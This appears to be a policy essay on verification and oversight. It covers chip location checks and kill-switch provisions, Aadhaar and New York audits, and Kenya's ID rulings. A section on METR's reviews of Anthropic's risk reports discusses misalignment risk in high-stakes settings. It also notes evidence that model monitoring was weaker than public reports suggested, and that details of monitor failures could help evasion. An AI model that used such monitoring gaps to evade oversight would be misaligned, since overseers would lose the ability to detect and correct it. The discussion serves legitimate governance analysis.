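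Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software has already acquired a new use. Nvidia described the software as optional when announcing it in December 2025. Less than a year later, the company announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use the software, Fleet Intelligence, for export-control audits, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports. Many people would consider the new purpose a good one, but the change still shows how quickly a tool for customers can become a condition of doing business, here without any new law.

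#### The kill-switch clause

The Chip Security Act is a bill on checking the location of exported chips. In Huizenga's version of June 2026, nothing in the relevant section "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would make it work only in certain places.

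The kill-switch clause seems weaker than a ban, although the CAIS Action Fund reads it as one. Stating that Congress isn't ordering the department to do something doesn't forbid the department from doing it.

The difference could matter because another part of the bill would require the department to assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms, first two years after the bill became law and then each year for three years. The review would cover ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. The department could then require any enhancement it found appropriate on exported chips without another vote in Congress. A court might well hold that the clause rules out a kill switch here too, but the drafters could remove the doubt by writing that the department "may not require" one.

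Earlier plans were more open about disabling chips. Representative Bill Foster, who first pushed for the bill, had talked about building in a kill switch, according to Wccftech's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce Chip Security Act*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law describes a version that told the department to assess mechanisms that could verify a chip's workload or slow down or disable the chip. The June 2026 text no longer names these mechanisms in its review, although the phrase "unauthorized use" is broad enough to include them.

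Huizenga's text of the bill would let the department check chip locations itself and require companies to supply data for its optional record of exported chips. That record would be well suited to other purposes, such as sanctions or industrial espionage. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, therefore overstates its data protections when it argues that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem.

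#### What Nvidia and China objected to

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate and disable its chips remotely. About two weeks later, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) said that the bill provided for a remote kill switch. This was an exaggeration, because the bill called for a study of such mechanisms but did not require them. Still, Chinese buyers had some reason to ask what a location check might lead to.

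Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. In an August statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", it argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. It compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government would have held keys that let investigators read people's communications. A researcher found a way around that system in 1994, and the chip was not widely adopted.

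This is a strong argument against a kill switch, because anyone who stole the signing key could halt data centres around the world, and the designers would have little chance of fixing a hardware flaw. It is a much weaker argument against location checks, because a server that times a chip's replies cannot stop the chip. Nvidia itself distinguishes software that customers control from hardware backdoors.

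Transformer suggests that Nvidia's underlying worry is losing the trust of foreign customers. That worry is reasonable even if the first version of the software is harmless, because a buyer in China can't easily confirm that a future update will only measure location and won't also let somebody disable the chips. Publishing the source code and letting owners inspect and refuse updates would reduce this fear, but owners who can refuse every update can also refuse the location check.

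China's motives were probably mixed, since the government also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but its questions show that the expectation of function creep can undermine verification before any creep occurs. If a state expects a location check to become a kill switch, it will try to avoid chips with location checks. The United States would then lose both the sale and the information, so it also has reason to make limits on later uses credible.

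### Answers limited to yes or no

Several proposals would let an inspector learn only the answer to an agreed question. A timing server could report that a chip is inside the permitted area without passing on the chip's address or the timing measurements. To check workloads, the jointly guarded clusters that Baker and colleagues propose could release only the result of an agreed test. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could show that a training run stayed below a computing limit without disclosing the model. But proofs about an entire large training run have so far needed far more computing than the training itself.

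The question has to be fixed in advance, because an inspector who can choose new questions could soon learn almost everything. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one country out of 200, since 2⁸ is 256. If a training run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, an inspector could find the total to within about 1% in nine questions by asking whether it was above a threshold and using each answer to choose the next threshold. An agreement should fix the threshold and how often inspectors may ask.

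Aadhaar's yes-or-no answers can also leak information through the records of each check. A bank may learn only that a fingerprint matched, but the identity authority learns that the person was dealing with a bank at that moment. Years of such records could reveal where someone banks, works and gets medical care. India's Supreme Court cut the retention period for this reason. A record of chip checks could similarly show when a company expanded or moved its work.

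Deleting logs quickly conflicts with keeping them long enough for somebody to contest a decision. One compromise is to encrypt the details of each check so that reading them requires keys from both the chip's owner and the inspector. The operator would keep only the answer and a hash of the encrypted file. If the owner disputed a refusal, the two sides could open that file without opening the others. An owner with something to hide could withhold its key, so the agreement would have to let inspectors treat a withheld key as a failed check.

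Chips could also use Austria's method. Each chip would combine an internal secret with a code for the purpose of the check, so an export-control office and a treaty inspector would see different identifiers for the same chip. Trusted platform modules, the components that sign attestations on ordinary computers, already support a related technique called Direct Anonymous Attestation. It lets a device prove that it is genuine without revealing which device it is. Each verifier can recognise a device it has checked before, but verifiers cannot match their records with one another's.

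Separate identifiers would make it harder to trace a missing chip from a sales record to an inspection, and such tracing is one of the main reasons to have a register. They would also do little to hide the identity of a very large data centre, since anyone could recognise a site with 100,000 chips by its size. They suit smaller owners and cloud customers better, because these are harder to recognise and pose less danger if inspectors can't trace every chip.

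Attestation could help keep an oversight system limited to the agreed question. Both sides would approve the program that computes the answer and record its hash. Chips set to accept only that program would not run one that answers a new question, such as one about customers. This works only if neither side can change that setting alone. Officials who wanted to use the system for something new would then have to ask openly, and the other side could refuse.

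## Independent audit, enforcement and redress

When rival states make an agreement, each has a reason to expose the other's breaches and some power to respond. A labourer whose fingerprint fails at a ration shop has neither the records nor the power, so somebody else has to find the fault and make the operator correct it. For Aadhaar, this job fell mainly to India's national auditor, whose report also revealed the duplicate numbers.

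### The audit of Aadhaar's operator

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India audited the identity authority for the financial years 2014–15 to 2018–19. The auditor first met the authority's managers in February 2019, discussed the findings with them in October 2020 and received the ministry's reply in June 2021. Parliament received the report on 5 and 6 April 2022, when the events it described were three to eight years old (Comptroller and Auditor General of India, *Audit Report on 'Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India' Presented*, 2022). The authority carried out 15.2 billion authentications in 2020–21 alone, so it probably handled more than 20 billion between the October 2020 meeting and publication.

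The authority generally supplied the records that the auditors requested, but some came very late and others never came. The missing records covered information security, the destruction of enrolment papers, details of authentications, customers' complaints, and audits of the organisations that use Aadhaar. The authority also said it had difficulty providing data from before it became a statutory body in July 2016, a span that made up nearly half of the audit period. The auditor listed these gaps and said it could give no assurance about the areas affected, so readers at least know which parts of the system were not checked.

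The authority had no system for analysing failed authentications and left residents to deal with the consequences. In 2018–19 residents updated their fingerprints or iris scans 30.4 million times. More than 73% of these updates were voluntary, with residents paying to replace faulty scans. The auditor recommended reviewing the fee because the authority couldn't identify the cause of the failures and residents were not to blame for the original poor scans.

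The authority fined enrolment agencies for defective work but waived penalties on the suppliers of its biometric matching software when they missed their contractual targets. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India said the waiver gave the suppliers an undue advantage and signalled acceptance of poor biometrics. There were 436 enrolment agencies in 2021 but only a few matching suppliers. This may explain the difference, because an operator can replace one agency much more easily than the software its whole register depends on. The auditor wanted penalties tied to the suppliers' error rates, with separate rates for false matches and missed matches.

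The authority's rules also required annual security audits of the organisations that send it authentication requests. A large share of these organisations had never had one. The authority had not ensured that their software could not store people's biometric data. The auditor recommended that the authority audit each organisation at least once every three years and consider suspending any that missed its annual audit.

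People who complained often waited a long time for an answer. Complaints to regional offices didn't get headquarters' attention, and the authority had no single record of all complaints, so it couldn't easily tell whether many complaints had separate causes or came from one fault recurring in different places. Understaffing probably contributed. In March 2021 the authority had filled 243 of its 349 posts, or about one employee for every 5.3 million Aadhaar numbers, though contractors did much of the work.

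### What the authority has corrected

The authority agreed to the auditor's recommendations at the October 2020 meeting, but it had already fixed some of the problems. Enrolment staff had been scanning documents directly into the database since 2016. Banks and phone companies had been paying for authentication since 2019. Before that, the authority had provided it free for years, which broke its own regulations.

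Later changes are harder to credit to the audit. The authority has expanded face authentication, which helps people with worn fingertips and was used for more than 100 million checks a month by mid-2025. This gives people another way to pass, but the authority can offer it without finding out why their fingerprints fail. In October 2025 the authority waived the biometric update fee for children aged 7 to 15 for a year, but raised it for adults from 100 to 125 rupees. The auditor had questioned whether residents should pay at all.

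Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which follows up the auditor's reports, questioned the authority about this report in July 2025, more than three years after its publication. Members asked about biometric failures and about ID numbers that were still active after their holders had died. The authority had deactivated about 12 million such numbers by that month and more than 20 million by late November. It had begun this work before the hearing, though the committee's attention may have sped it up.

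### When the operator also makes the rules

The Aadhaar Act lets the authority run the central database, write the regulations for using it, charge fees, inspect the organisations that use it and remove people's numbers. The authority also receives complaints about these activities. Each role can make another harder to perform honestly. If the authority fines a supplier for bad matching, it admits that its register contains errors. If it suspends a bank that skipped an audit, it loses fees and disrupts a service it wants people to use. When a resident complains about a failed scan, the authority has to investigate its own system.

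Payment customers in India are better off, because the National Payments Corporation of India runs UPI and the central bank regulates it. If a bank doesn't settle a complaint within 30 days, the customer can take it to the central bank's ombudsman for free. In Brazil, the central bank both operates and regulates Pix. It can therefore tighten security rules quickly, as it did after the thefts through connecting companies, but there is no separate regulator to judge whether its earlier rules were too lax.

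The original Aadhaar Act made the conflict worse by allowing courts to hear a criminal case only if the authority or someone it had authorised filed the complaint. If a bank leaked a woman's identity details, she couldn't bring a case under the Act herself. The Supreme Court said in its 2018 judgment that individuals should have this right, and in 2019 Parliament amended the Act to let them complain to a court about offences such as impersonation, unauthorised disclosure and misuse by an organisation that checks Aadhaar numbers. But only the authority can file a complaint about the offences most likely to embarrass it, which are breaking into the central database and tampering with its data.

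The 2019 amendment also introduced civil penalties of up to 10 million rupees for organisations that break the Aadhaar rules. The authority appoints the official who decides these cases, and the official can open one only after the authority complains. Residents therefore can't use this route to make the authority follow its own rules. India's new Data Protection Board should eventually provide another route. The government published the necessary rules in November 2025 but gave organisations 18 months before the main duties apply.

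A chip-checking system could easily combine the same roles. Nvidia makes the chips, runs the Fleet Intelligence software that reports their location, and decides which customers must use it. If the Commerce Department accepted the software's results as proof of compliance, a cloud company that was wrongly flagged would have to complain to Nvidia. The cloud company should be able to appeal to someone outside Nvidia who can inspect the software's records and order a correction.

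### Kenya's courts and the Huduma Namba

India's Supreme Court ruled on Aadhaar eight years after the first enrolment, when more than a billion people already had a number. Kenyan judges intervened at a much earlier stage of the Huduma Namba ("service number" in Swahili), a national identity number. The government created it in 2018 through a few clauses in a law that amended many others.

Civil society groups sued before mass registration began in spring 2019. One was the Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long struggled to get identity cards. In April the High Court let registration continue but temporarily barred the government from making it compulsory or collecting DNA or GPS coordinates. In January 2020 three judges struck down the DNA and GPS provisions. They allowed the rest of the scheme only if the government first put an adequate legal framework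 in place.

The government then issued regulations, appointed a data protection commissioner and started distributing cards in November 2020. Eleven months later another High Court judge annulled the distribution because the government had not done a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and how to reduce them. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires one before any high-risk use of personal data. The government argued that it had collected the data before the Act took effect, but the judge applied the Act anyway and ordered the government to do the assessment before any further processing.

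The judge's task was unusually simple because he only had to decide whether the assessment existed. He didn't need the database or an expert to interpret it. An AI law could include similar duties, such as filing a test report before release, and a court with no technical staff could enforce them. But such a duty ensures only that someone writes a document, so officials could comply by writing a poor assessment unless somebody competent had to read it.

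Government staff had already registered more than 35 million people by the end of spring 2019, and the rulings didn't undo that. Still, few services depended on the new number, so stopping it caused little disruption. The refugee database, by contrast, was already in daily use when its errors reached the courts. After the 2022 election, a new government dropped the Huduma Namba and introduced a successor, the Maisha Namba, which courts also suspended for a time.

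### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City was the first place to require independent audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates have had to commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance (Langley 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races:

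impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law's main purpose is to make these numbers public. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it may then face a discrimination claim under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 (under 5%) and the required notices from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. When an employer has posted nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty.

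The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that found its enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one case of potential non-compliance, while the auditors found 17 (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). By the department's count, about 3% of the companies had a problem, but the share was probably closer to half.

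The department mostly waited for complaints and received only two in two years, partly because the city's helpline often failed to connect callers to the right office. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls never reached it. A more basic problem is that a rejected candidate may not know an algorithm was involved unless the employer notifies her, so the employers most likely to break the law are among the least likely to attract a complaint.

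Each day of use counts as a separate violation, with a fine of $500 for the first and up to $1,500 for each later one, so 100 days of use could cost an employer $149,000. Weak detection is more of a problem than the size of the fines. If the department finds one violator in 17, the expected fine for those 100 days falls to under $9,000, and an employer may reasonably decide to risk it.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. The comptroller's staff have also criticised how the city tracks its own AI. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to report the tools they use, the method that left most of the Dutch government's AI systems out of the national register.

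### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest outside reviews of a leading AI company so far were not required by law. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models and has invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, to assess them. In the 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, in a setting where that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse, which it had failed to notice earlier.

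METR's staff examined the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Their paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during the company's checks.

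They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but attributed this to the models' limited capabilities rather than to good safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the next model, which is likely to be more capable, will also be low-risk.

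The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, because details of how a monitor fails could help somebody evade it. But without the review, anyone who read only the public version wouldn't have known that it gave too favourable a view of the monitoring.

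#### Better access, less to publish

An earlier review, published by METR in May 2026, had led to a correction (METR, 2026). It assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, mostly because of evidence from elsewhere, but found the survey far too weak to support it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

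METR's access then increased considerably. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools.

The team published its first results on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic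 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Such a disclosure, like the Indian auditor's list of missing files, lets readers see what they have to take on trust. The public still can't check the reasoning, but it can ask better-informed questions. A government inspector with security clearance could also review the redacted evidence without publishing it, providing a second opinion at little commercial risk.

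#### What an evaluator can hold a company to

The Indian auditor could compare the authority's conduct with its own regulations, such as the rule on annual audits. METR has much less to compare against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can still catch a miscounted survey, but whether the overall risk is "low" remains a matter of judgement. Cotra argues that outsiders need to see the evidence for standards to develop.

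Evaluators' independence is also a problem because Anthropic chooses them, and even one that takes no money needs the company's permission to carry out another evaluation. Anthropic does accept that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally.

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this kind of dependence can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported excessive particulate emissions at 7% of plants, but the true figure was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.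 The trial can't separate the effect of central payment from that of the repeat measurements, but an AI regulator could at least copy both. It could charge every developer a fee, and use the money to pay evaluators it chooses and to have some of their tests repeated.

### Regulators' staff and powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, enforces US export controls on AI chips. It can fine companies, block their exports and put foreign firms on the Entity List, which generally means nobody may send them controlled American technology without a licence. In 2023 it fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

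The bureau has had only around 500 employees in recent years, and chips are a small part of their work, which also covers aircraft parts, chemicals and thousands of other goods. Congress raised its budget from $191 million to $235 million for 2026. In 2025 it had about a dozen export-control officers abroad, and just one covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region that includes Singapore and Malaysia. In fiscal 2023 the bureau completed around 1,500 checks on foreign buyers across all goods.

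The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on research funding and policy. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and order developers to change a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also recommend that the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, and testing a leading model requires specialists whom the companies can pay far more than the Office can.

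### What made operators act

In the cases below, the operators changed most when an outside body could set a deadline and impose a penalty. The cases are few and very different, so they are only weak evidence for this.

| Check | Access to evidence | Published | Deadline | Cost of ignoring it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian audit of Aadhaar | Partial | Yes, in 2022 | None the auditor could enforce | Embarrassment | Authority agreed; few corrections clearly due to the audit |
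| Kenyan ruling of 2021 | Enough to see that a document was missing | Yes | Assessment before further processing | An illegal scheme | Card distribution annulled |
| New York comptroller's audit | The city's own case reviews | Yes | None the comptroller could enforce | Embarrassment | Promise to adopt most recommendations |
| METR's 2026 reviews | From one report to employee-like | Partly | None | Embarrassment | A planned revision, then wider access |
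| US checks on buyers in China | Site visits | Lists of companies | Two periods of 60 days | Trade restrictions | China allowed many delayed visits |

Raw data mattered most where the operator had reported on itself. The comptroller's staff found 16 missed cases by going back to the same companies, and METR based its doubts about Anthropic's monitoring on nonpublic examples. Publication let other people use the findings, but neither access to the data nor publication made anyone act by a particular date.

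The American checks in China show how a deadline can help inspectors get access. US officials can visit Chinese buyers only with the consent of China's commerce ministry, which for years often delayed giving it. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that if a host government prevented a visit for 60 days, the bureau would put the buyer on a public list of companies it couldn't verify, which makes trade with them harder. If the visit was still blocked after another 60 days, the bureau would move the buyer to the much stricter Entity List. That December, the bureau removed 25 Chinese companies from the first list because the ministry had let the visits go ahead.

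An AI agreement could use the same approach for a data centre operator that refuses an inspection or a developer that won't give an evaluator its logs. A fixed period leaves time for innocent delays, and everyone knows the consequence in advance. The regulator also doesn't have to prove a violation that only the missing evidence could establish.

But the penalty has to threaten something the other side still wants. When the 25 Chinese companies left the first list, the bureau moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing visits. Russia was already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine and had little American trade left to lose. A state that had already stockpiled enough chips for a large training run might also accept a ban on buying more.
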